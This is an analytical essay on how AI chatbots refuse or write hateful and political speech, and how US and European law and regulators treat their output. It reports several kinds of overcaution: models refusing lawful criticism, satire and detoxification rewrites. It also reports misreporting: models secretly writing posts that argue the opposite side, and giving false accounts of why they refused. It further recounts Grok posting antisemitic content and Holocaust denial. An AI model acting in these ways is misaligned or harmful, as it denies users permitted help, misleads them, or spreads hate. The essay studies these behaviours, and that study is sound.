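| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
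| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Only the two Chinese models refused to supply arguments, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre or the treatment of Uyghurs. The law is a plausible explanation for these refusals, since Chinese rules require generative AI to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", as *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* notes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all 24 sets of arguments but only 23 of the 40 posts, and no comparable rule explains the difference.

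First Amendment law and European law both allow the posts, though Claude's pattern looks a little like European law, which is mostly concerned with what people publish. A Facebook post has a different audience from a list of arguments, but it also requires the model to take a side. A developer that wanted its model to seem politically neutral might therefore produce the same pattern without considering publication.

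Anthropic's 2024 model had refused every request for a Facebook post, and Google's had refused two-thirds of them. Both companies' newer models complied clearly more often, though part of the increase may come from the change in requests. The smaller differences in the table deserve less weight. GPT-5 ranked ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 by only four requests, and the researchers sent each request once, in English, with no follow-up. They also entered 12 requests by hand in each model's chat interface and found no significant difference in refusals.

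SpeechMap, a volunteer project, tests models on a much larger scale by asking them to write contentious speech. By the time it tested xAI's Grok 4.20 in 2026, it had collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. Mistral led its ranking of companies at that time, ahead of xAI. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 fully complied with 51% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 29%. Grok 4.20's default depended on whether it reasoned before answering. It complied with 98% of requests when it did, but only 63% when it did not.

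SpeechMap has also recorded a model's default changing very quickly. Grok 4 Fast at first complied with about 78% of requests, an unusually low rate for an xAI model. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI edited the model's system prompt to reduce refusals, and compliance rose to 94% with reasoning and 98% without it. If a new speech law had taken effect between the two tests, a researcher could easily have attributed the change to the law.

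These scores depend partly on the grader, which is a language model. SpeechMap replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast as the grader, mainly to save money, and about 5% of the judgements changed. Most companies' scores hardly moved, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost six points. xAI ranks near the top, so using its model as the grader creates a possible conflict of interest, although SpeechMap publishes its data and anyone can grade the answers again.

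The newest large models in these speech tests date from early 2026. Grok 4 Fast changed quickly, so the percentages may not apply to the chatbots people were using by the end of that year.

### Answers that argue the opposite

A model can also fail to do what a user asks without saying so. To look for this, Greene and Shapiro (2025), in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned 50 headlines from American news outlets into 264 opinion questions. They asked GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 to answer each question both "yes" and "no", and then to write a social media post for each side.

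No model refused a request outright. The direct answers took the requested side more than 90% of the time, but the posts were less reliable. When Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek each argued "yes" 22% of the time. When they asked for "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11% of posts and DeepSeek in 13%. Gemini reversed only 2% to 3% of its posts. The researchers counted a reversed post as a refusal, and by that measure GPT-4o refused about one post in six, though a study that looked only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have found no refusals.

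Some of the reversals are hard to connect with any speech law. GPT-4o reversed four of the five posts that were supposed to argue against free-speech principles. When asked to argue that suspending a professor for comments on Gaza would not infringe academic freedom, for example, it defended the professor. The First Amendment also protects people who argue for less free speech, so it gives no reason to reverse these posts, although doing so might look like an American attitude to speech.

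The posts on LGBT subjects come closer to where American and European law differ. Some were meant to say that people should feel ashamed of being bisexual. American law protects such a post, while French law, which punishes public insults based on sexual orientation, might not. When asked to argue "yes" on LGBT questions, Grok and Gemini reversed 13% of posts, DeepSeek 27% and GPT-4o 33%. But there were only a few such questions, and most probably called for posts that a French court would not punish.

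Greene and Shapiro used GPT-4o to decide which side each post took, and it agreed with human coders 89% of the time. Its 11% error rate is as large as some of the reversal rates they report, so the 22% figures are more convincing than the lower ones.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because everything in the answer may be accurate. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* compared models' descriptions of political figures and counted an omission when a model left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned. GPT-4o left out a widely reported crime for 9% of the 310 figures from one group of developed countries. Answer length may partly explain this, since models that wrote shorter answers tended to omit more.

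### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about posts, has come closest to testing whether national law affects refusals. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) kept the request the same and changed the country it concerned. Five of the places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The other five have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

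In March 2026, the researchers sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. Each request was about one of four targets in each place, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and the researchers repeated it five times. They received 13,524 answers.

Two of the requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical limerick. The models refused these requests 14% of the time for the permissive places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. The difference remained statistically significant after allowing for variation between models, places and targets.

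Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to write criticism. GPT-5.2 refused almost equally often for permissive and restrictive places, at 23% and 24%. Llama 4 Maverick refused no requests about the permissive places but 30% of those about the restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest reported gap, refusing 16% and 59%. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping.

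The models may have been applying Thai or Saudi law to these queries, which came from Australia, where all of this criticism is legal. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy, when it declined to criticise the Thai king. But a model's explanation is poor evidence of why it refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes claimed that it never writes protest material about any political leader, although it wrote protest flyers about Trump.

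The legal explanation fits Taiwan poorly. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, mostly because of Anthropic's models. Those models may have refused because the subject was sensitive rather than because of local law.

Concern for the user's safety could also explain the gap. The researchers asked the models whether there were good reasons to join a protest. When the models advised against it, their reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of answers about the restrictive places and 12% of answers about the permissive ones. A model that has learned from news reports that Thailand jails people for insulting the king might refuse to write the flyer even if nobody trained it to respect Thai law. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause.

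Criticising a government isn't hate speech, and American and European courts both strongly protect such criticism. The 14% and 34% therefore don't measure where a model draws the line on hate, but they show that the country named in a request can change the answer even when the user is somewhere else. If the same happened with hateful content, a model might refuse a user in Ohio who mentioned Leipzig but answer one who mentioned Cleveland.

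The two requests involving violence are more useful for comparing models with *Brandenburg*. As the Oversight Board worded them, one asked for "a reasoned argument" that violence against the target was justified, and the other for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. American law protects both kinds of text in nearly all circumstances, because neither urges immediate violence. The models still refused 94% of these requests for the permissive places, which include the United States, and 92% for the restrictive ones.

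Most of these models are much stricter than American law on violent advocacy. They may also be stricter than European law, since a Strasbourg judge would consider whether the limerick was obviously satire and whether anyone was likely to act on it. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast were partial exceptions. Gemini refused 72% of the violent requests but supplied the reasoned argument almost half the time, drawing on ideas such as the right to revolution. Grok refused 73% and was more willing to write the limerick than the argument.

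The researchers turned off the cloud companies' extra filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. This makes it easier to attribute the refusals to the models themselves, but the consumer chatbots built on them could well refuse more.

### Languages, places and trigger words

None of these studies compared users in different countries. The Oversight Board excluded that comparison from its study and sent every query from Australia. The studies therefore leave open whether a leading chatbot gives a user in Munich and a user in Ohio the same answer to the same hateful request.

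Researchers have compared languages more often than locations, though a user's language is a poor guide to where they are. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* covers 2,371 political figures and six languages, none of them German. Models refused only 3.3% of the requests. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese, while Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek refused most in Arabic. The speech laws of the developers' home countries (the United States, France and China) seem unlikely to explain that pattern.

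A law can still affect a model by changing the text available in a language. The same paper cites earlier research in which Western models avoided subjects banned in China when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan. This is probably because the models learned Simplified Chinese from censored text. Laws against Holocaust denial could conceivably affect German answers similarly by removing denial from German websites, but nobody appears to have tested this.

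*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small open models in French and German on harmless requests that look dangerous. For requests that seemed to involve violence, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 15% in French and 13% in German. Adding a preface that mentioned a supreme court to the same requests raised the rates to 40% and 54%, though it made none of the requests more harmful. Telling a model about German law in a test may therefore increase refusals simply because the prompt sounds legal.

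Hateful words can also trigger refusals when the user is trying to remove them. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful texts to make them harmless. No law forbids such rewriting, but the models often refused, particularly when the original was very toxic or attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. European Union law requires states to protect people against incitement based on nationality or religion, but does not require this for political ideology.

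Im and colleagues greatly reduced the refusals by translating the English texts into Chinese, having the models rewrite them, and translating the results back. The meaning stayed much the same, so the refusals must have depended partly on the English wording. Refusals that disappear on translation are unlikely to reflect a judgment about what the law allows.

### Holocaust denial and antisemitism

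The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested AI models with requests that American and German law clearly treat differently. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats that its researchers held with six models between August and October 2025. According to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, the researchers asked for talking points to support an article denying the Holocaust, and scored refusals higher if they came with an explanation.

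The ADL's announcement does not give a refusal rate for the request. It reports that models were generally better at refuting Holocaust denial and old stereotypes about Jews than at countering anti-Zionist or extremist material. Claude scored highest overall, with 80 points out of 100. Grok's public post denying the Holocaust is evidence that at least one chatbot can produce such text, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often it does so.

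The ADL measured whether models recognise and rebut prejudice, which neither the First Amendment nor European hate-speech law requires. The models did worst at summarising documents. Some summaries repeated an argument that Jews control the financial system without calling it harmful or giving the other side. A historian might want such a summary and could lawfully read it in Germany or the United States, but the ADL would still mark it down.

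Claude came first in the ADL's ranking and seventh of eight in the test by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues. These results need not conflict, because the ADL gives credit for refusing to help spread prejudice, while Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues give credit for helping with lawful but controversial requests. A cautious model will tend to do well on the first test and badly on the second. Anyone who cites one of the rankings as a measure of how well a model handles hate speech is therefore also taking a position on how much of it a chatbot should write.

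### What a refusal is evidence of

Both American and German law allow the Facebook posts in the 2025 test, so a model that followed either would have written them all. Claude Sonnet 4's 17 refusals therefore count against the idea that it follows either law, and suggest a company rule or an accident of training. Grok 4's perfect score does not show that it follows American rather than German law, because a model that followed German law exactly would also have scored 100%.

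The same reasoning applies to Holocaust denial, and a little arithmetic makes it clearer. Suppose someone is deciding whether a model follows German law or a general company ban on demeaning content. After seeing the model refuse a denial essay, they should multiply the odds in favour of German law by

P(refusal if the model follows German law) / P(refusal if it follows the company ban).

If German law and the company ban would each make a refusal 95% likely, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a refusal doesn't help distinguish between them. Suppose the user then says the essay is only for private reading, which German law would not forbid. A model following German law might now write the essay 90% of the time, and one following the company ban 10% of the time. If the model writes it, the odds in favour of German law rise ninefold. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why one request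 for which the explanations predict different responses can provide more evidence than hundreds of refusals that every explanation predicts.

### A test built on legal disagreement

No published study appears to have measured refusals using requests chosen because American and European law treat them differently. The closest study, *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), compared European laws with one another and tested whether models could classify posts, not whether they would write them.

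Three people with training in law or criminology judged 100 hateful tweets under Greek, Italian and British law. All three considered only 4 of the tweets prosecutable under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under British law. They often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.19 for Greek law and a little over 0.4 for the other two, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Two of the experts did not think the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" necessarily had a racial motive, while the third considered it prosecutable given the political background.

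Korre and colleagues then asked two models to rate the tweets on a four-step scale from not prosecutable to prosecutable. Giving the models the text of the law did not reliably make their ratings more accurate. With the text, Llama 3's average error fell from 1.72 steps to 1.42 under British law but rose from 1.84 to 1.94 under Italian law. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which concerns German defamation law, likewise describes current systems as only partly able to apply one country's criminal thresholds.

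In a better test, lawyers qualified in each country would first judge whether each text would be legal if the user published it, without seeing any model's answers. The researchers would keep only the texts on which the lawyers agreed. This would exclude many interesting borderline cases, but the researchers couldn't say what a law-abiding model should do in those cases. *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses posts censored in five countries, including Germany and France, which could supply realistic material. The lawyers would still have to check these posts, because a platform may block a post that no court would punish.

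The researchers would then change one legal fact at a time. The table shows what four possible defaults predict for an adult user.

| Request | American law everywhere | German law everywhere | Law of the user's country | Company ban on demeaning content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial essay to post from Ohio | Writes | Refuses | Writes | Refuses |
| Denial essay to post from Munich | Writes | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
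| Denial essay to read privately in Munich | Writes | Writes | Writes | Refuses |
| Crude joke about a nationality to post from Munich | Writes | Probably writes | Probably writes | Refuses |

To stay outside Section 130, the joke would have to insult people without denying their equal worth as human beings. The four requests are used together because they give each column a different pattern. No real model will match a column perfectly, so the researchers should look at how its refusal rate changes from row to row.

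Researchers would also need to separate the effect of law from the effect of a place name. "Munich" might make a model more cautious because it associates the city with Nazi history. To test this, the researchers could add the same place names to requests that are equally unpleasant but lawful in both countries, such as the joke. If mentioning Munich instead of Ohio raises refusals of the denial essay by 30 points and refusals of the joke by 20, only the remaining 10 points could reflect a legal difference. A preface about an unrelated area of law, such as tax, would show how much of any effect comes from legal language alone.

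Researchers should vary language and location separately, so that some users in Ohio write in German and some in Munich write in English. They should name the places in the text and also send the requests from computers there, because a company may use location data that never appears in the model's answers. They should test both the bare model and the consumer chatbot. If only the chatbot refuses, the cause is more likely a filter or a system prompt than the model's training.

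A simple comparison needs nearly 400 independent answers in each condition to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 50% to 60%. Using the same set of requests in both conditions would reduce that number, but the set should contain many different requests, because the result of sending one request 400 times might depend on its particular wording. People who do not know which country the user named should grade at least a sample of the answers. They should record open refusals, essays that argue the opposite of what was requested, and essays that are deliberately weak.

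Researchers could find out whether a law caused the behaviour by running the test before and after the law changes. The Bundesrat's proposal to punish denial of Israel's right to exist would offer a good opportunity if the Bundestag passed it. Researchers would need to start testing well before the law took effect and include requests that the law does not cover, since an edit to a system prompt can raise or lower refusals of all kinds of requests.

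## Pressure from regulators, governments and courts

Chatbot developers face broad laws on platforms, AI and publishing, because neither the European Union nor the United States has a statute listing the hateful texts that a chatbot must refuse to write. Officials disagree about how to apply these laws. xAI's Grok has tested them more than any other chatbot. It answers people on the social network X in public posts, so laws limited to public statements can apply to what it writes.

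### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

During the first weekend of July 2025, xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Grok claimed that weekend that Jews secretly control the media to spread hatred of white people, according to Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. When asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", Grok named Adolf Hitler.

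On July 8 xAI began deleting posts and removed the line from the prompt. It also said it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, apparently with a filter. The company later blamed an update made late on July 7, which it said had accidentally reactivated old instructions for 16 hours (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). That doesn't explain the weekend posts, which came earlier. About a week after the deletions, the published prompt for the new Grok 4 again included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*.

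No American government could have punished the Grok posts. X users and the Anti-Defamation League had complained about them, Wlodarczak-Semczuk (2025) reported for Reuters in *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments*. A Turkish court had separately blocked some of Grok's content after the authorities complained of insults to President Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values.

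Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, wrote to the European Commission on July 9 asking it to investigate. He suspected that the harm was by design rather than by accident, and pointed to the line in the prompt. He also told a radio station, "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence."

His complaint covered both Grok's insults against Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and its conspiracy theories about Jews. The European Court of Human Rights expects politicians to tolerate harsh criticism, so Poland would have had a much weaker case for punishing a person who posted the insults than one who posted the antisemitism. The Commission replied that it took the matter very seriously but did not name any legal step.

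The Commission had already been investigating X since December 2023. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and inadequate access to data for researchers. Noude (2026), in *Elon Musk*, mistakenly describes the fine as a penalty for failing to fight disinformation and hate speech. The Commission has not fined anyone for Grok's antisemitic posts.

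### The Auschwitz post and the Paris inquiry

In November 2025 Grok posted a reply in French on X which claimed that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus. The reply also claimed that the cyanide residues there were too small to be consistent with repeated killing, according to LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025). The two French rights groups filed a criminal complaint and referred the post to Arcom, the French media regulator. Several ministers called the post "manifestly illicit" and reported it to the Paris prosecutor under a rule that obliges public officials to report possible crimes. French law punishes people who contest Nazi crimes against humanity.

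Grok's account later posted that the reply had been wrong and no longer appeared on X. When the Associated Press asked Grok about Auschwitz on November 21, its answers seemed historically accurate. This suggests that the denial was not Grok's usual answer, although a few questions asked after a public scandal are weak evidence.

The prosecutor already had an inquiry into X that she could extend. It began with two reports in January 2025, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official, about the alleged use of X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris (2025)). The prosecutor's statement of February 2026, reproduced in CyberInsider (2026), lists contesting crimes against humanity among the suspected offences and gives Grok as one reason for widening the inquiry. French gendarmes searched X's Paris offices on February 3. Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former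 chief executive, did not attend voluntary interviews on April 20.

On May 6, 2026, the Paris prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The offences she listed include contesting a crime against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok (Parquet de Paris (2026)). She asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal investigation. Formal investigation makes someone a suspect with a right to see the case file, and it can end without a trial. Musk had called the inquiry "politically motivated" in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

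It will be hard to hold anyone liable on the denial charge. French law on public statements assigns liability first to the director of the publication, failing that to the author, and failing that to the "producer" of an online service. Grok's reply had no human author, and probably no director had approved it. That leaves the producer, the category under which French courts fined Julien Sanchez for other people's comments on his Facebook page. But French law generally exempts companies from criminal liability for offences of this kind, so the suspect would have to be a person. Yaccarino left X in July 2025, four months before the post. The prosecutor's request covers nine groups of offences, and the companies and Yaccarino may be named in it for the others.

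In a book about to be published in late August 2026, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. By early December, no French court appeared to have ruled on who, if anyone, was criminally responsible for the Auschwitz post. The Commission had also not decided a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok, which is described in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*.

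### When the Digital Services Act reaches a chatbot

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Union's main law on online platforms, does not define hate speech. Under Article 3(h), content is illegal if it breaks EU law or "the law of any Member State", provided that the national law complies with EU law. The preamble gives hate speech as an example of illegal content and says that the concept of illegal content should broadly reflect the rules that apply offline. What is illegal under the Act therefore differs where national laws differ, as they do on denying the Armenian genocide.

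The word "any" could be read to mean that a platform must treat a post as illegal everywhere if one of the 27 countries forbids it. Verfassungsblog's *To Define Is Just to Define* (2024) argues against this reading with a hypothetical dispute in which a user in France posts a comment on Facebook about a user in Germany. Facebook's European headquarters are in Ireland, and the comment would be illegal only in Hungary and Spain, which have no connection with either user. If that were enough to make the comment illegal everywhere, the strictest law in Europe would govern everyone's speech. The article concludes that the ordinary rules for choosing between countries' laws still apply, and that platforms mostly avoid the problem by enforcing their own terms of service.

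It is unclear whether the EU's Digital Services Act covers chatbots, because it regulates intermediaries, which transmit or store information for other people, while a chatbot composes its own text. The Act does cover Grok's public posts, because they appear on X, a platform large enough to have the strictest duties. X must assess the risks of its service and "related systems", but Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that platforms should not be able to choose which of their services to leave out of their assessments.

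ChatGPT comes under the Digital Services Act because it can search the web. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts both with and without searching (quoted in Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

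That leaves it unclear whether the designation covers a user's request for a Holocaust-denial leaflet, since ChatGPT could write one without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could count as a related system of the search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued before the designation that ChatGPT is also a hosting service because it stores users' feedback. This is a stretch, because storing a user's feedback is different from hosting the model's answer.

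From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of spreading illegal content and harming fundamental rights under the EU's Digital Services Act, and it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if it fails to comply. Those rights include freedom of expression, so a full assessment would cover needless refusals as well as hateful answers. The Act does not require ChatGPT to refuse any particular text. Its rules on dissemination cover information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, so they do not apply to a draft in a private chat.

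The designation may at first help researchers more than users, because approved researchers will be able to ask OpenAI for data on these risks. If the Commission treats ordinary chat as a related system, the researchers could ask for refusal rates by country.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 forbids certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of manipulation, but does not ban hateful output. Since August 2025 it has also required companies that develop general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

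The Act's preamble mentions the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" as a possible systemic risk. But the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, which most large developers use to show compliance, focuses on four other dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Developers who follow the code must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights. A developer could reasonably conclude that a model does not create a systemic risk by writing one denial leaflet, but that conclusion would be harder to defend if the model wrote thousands for an automated campaign.

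The preamble also states that a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into one answer may count as a search engine under the Digital Services Act. The Commission's decision on ChatGPT therefore followed an idea lawmakers had written down two years earlier. Lena-Maria Böswald of the German think tank Interface, quoted in Gulf News' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, expects the Digital Services Act to widen OpenAI's existing risk-management duties. *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, says the duties don't fit together neatly. A developer may have to document a model's behaviour under the AI Act and assess the same model's effect on public debate under the Digital Services Act.

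### Who is liable for what a chatbot writes

German civil courts have been more willing than criminal courts to hold developers responsible for output. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after Grok's account on X posted that taxpayers fund Campact, a German campaign group that is funded by donations. The court held that xAI had made the statement its own by publishing it through that account. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a copyright case over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI had argued that its users were responsible for the output, but the court held the company responsible because it had chosen the training data and run the models.

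Neither case concerned hate speech, and Hamburg's reasoning depends partly on publication, but it could still matter for Holocaust denial. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1979 that denying the murder of the Jews insults every person of Jewish descent living in the country, and that each of them can sue. A Jewish resident of Munich who came across a post like Grok's on Auschwitz could probably cite both rulings to seek an injunction against xAI. The plaintiff would not have to prove that anyone at xAI wanted to stir up hatred.

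A prosecutor would need that kind of proof. German criminal courts convict people rather than companies, though authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences. An engineer who wrote a careless system prompt did not intend a particular denial post. The position might change if a company knew its model kept producing such posts and left it running.

American courts have been more cautious about holding a developer liable for false statements. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against Walters, a radio host, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and Walters had not shown that the company was at fault. The contrast with Hamburg is smaller than it looks, because Walters sought damages, which are harder to get than an order to stop repeating a claim.

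Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields American websites from most lawsuits over content supplied by others, may not protect chatbot developers. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that it would not cover text generated by an AI system. This hardly matters for hateful content, such as a leaflet denying the Holocaust, because American law gives nobody a right to sue over the content itself.

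### Whether a chatbot's output is protected speech

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with one. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025, in the first prominent American ruling on this question, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

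In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Conway did not decide whether chatbot output is protected speech, though the ruling is often cited as holding that it is unprotected. She also let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the same difficulty in a separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court protected platforms' choices about what to show. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave it to determine what counts as hateful. She doubted whether a human would then have made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects. Her example is close to how developers train chatbots. OpenAI wrote a detailed rule on hateful content, with examples, so its choice is easy to identify.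 It would be harder to identify a human choice behind a refusal that a model learned accidentally from its training labels.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects AI output, partly because developers make choices about it and partly because people use it to speak and to learn. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) is a good precedent for protecting output because people learn from it. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it, relying on the readers' rights rather than the foreign senders'.

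Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a developer does not know what its model will output and usually has no message to convey through a given answer. On this view, a law about output regulates the behaviour of a machine. A critic of the listeners' argument could add that the pamphlets in *Lamont* were written by people, unlike AI output.

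Salib's point is strongest for an answer that surprises everyone, such as Grok's post on Auschwitz. It is weaker for a government ban on hateful output, because the government would be choosing which opinions a tool may help people express. Even if the model has no rights and its developer never intended the words, the person who asked for an expulsion leaflet wants to publish a political opinion. A court would probably see viewpoint discrimination in a law that let the tool write only the leaflet opposing expulsion.

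If Salib is right that AI output is not protected speech, one American state could order chatbots to refuse demeaning content, and another could order them to produce it on request. Anyone who wants courts to take this view so that governments can restrict hate should expect some governments to use the same power to forbid refusals.

### The order on "woke AI"

The US federal government has so far put pressure on AI developers through its purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and serve as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build ideological judgements into a model's answers unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such an ideology, and cites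 an image generator that changed the race of historical figures.

In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. A company that breaks the principles can lose its contract and have to pay for its model's removal. A developer can satisfy part of the order by giving the agency its specification or system prompt.

The order does not require a model to write hateful content, and a truthful model would correct Holocaust denial. But an official could object to OpenAI's ban on demeaning language as an ideological judgement, particularly where it affects arguments about gender identity. OpenAI's best answer would be that it publishes the rule. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public.

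The First Amendment limits how far the government can use contracts to change those models. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make health groups adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding. The government may decide what it buys, but it has a weaker legal case for using the purchase to control what a company says elsewhere. A developer may still change its public model, because one version is cheaper to maintain and officials can be unpredictable customers.

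xAI's experience suggests that antisemitic output was no bar to federal business. Within a week of Grok's praise of Hitler, the company announced contracts with the American government, including the Department of Defense.

### American opposition to European rules

American officials have also tried to stop European law from affecting speech in the United States. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and X. He warned that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws could be an unfair or deceptive practice. He was particularly worried that companies would simplify compliance by applying a foreign rule to everyone, even where the foreign government had not asked them to.

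Ferguson's theory is untested and would face a serious objection in court, since *Moody* suggests that the First Amendment protects a company's choice to adopt a strict worldwide rule because it prefers one. The letter's warning is more plausible when applied to a company that promises Americans free expression while quietly applying German law to them.

The administration has also put pressure on Europeans. By February 2026 it had imposed visa bans on people involved in technology regulation, including the former European commissioner Thierry Breton, and was preparing a trade investigation, according to *Searching for Answers*. The bans also covered two leaders of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. The Commission still designated ChatGPT six months later, extending the law to an American chatbot, but the threats may have slowed enforcement. Vergnolle describes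 intense American pressure on European regulators and treats the unfinished Grok inquiry as a test of whether they will resist it.

### One global rule or several local ones

A company that sells the same product everywhere often finds it simplest to follow the rules of its strictest large market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect" when that market is the European Union. The effect depends on local versions being expensive to make. Adding a country-specific rule to a chatbot's system prompt or filter costs little, so under her theory the effect should be fairly weak here.

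A French case against Yahoo shows how one country's speech law can affect users elsewhere, even where a local restriction is possible. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo objected that it could not reliably tell who was in France, though expert witnesses estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users. Within weeks Yahoo banned most such items from its auctions worldwide, while denying that the order was the reason. Americans lost access to sales that were lawful in the United States.

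European courts can sometimes order a platform to remove content worldwide. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not prevent national courts from issuing such orders. Whether an order is allowed depends on national and international law, and an American court might refuse to enforce it.

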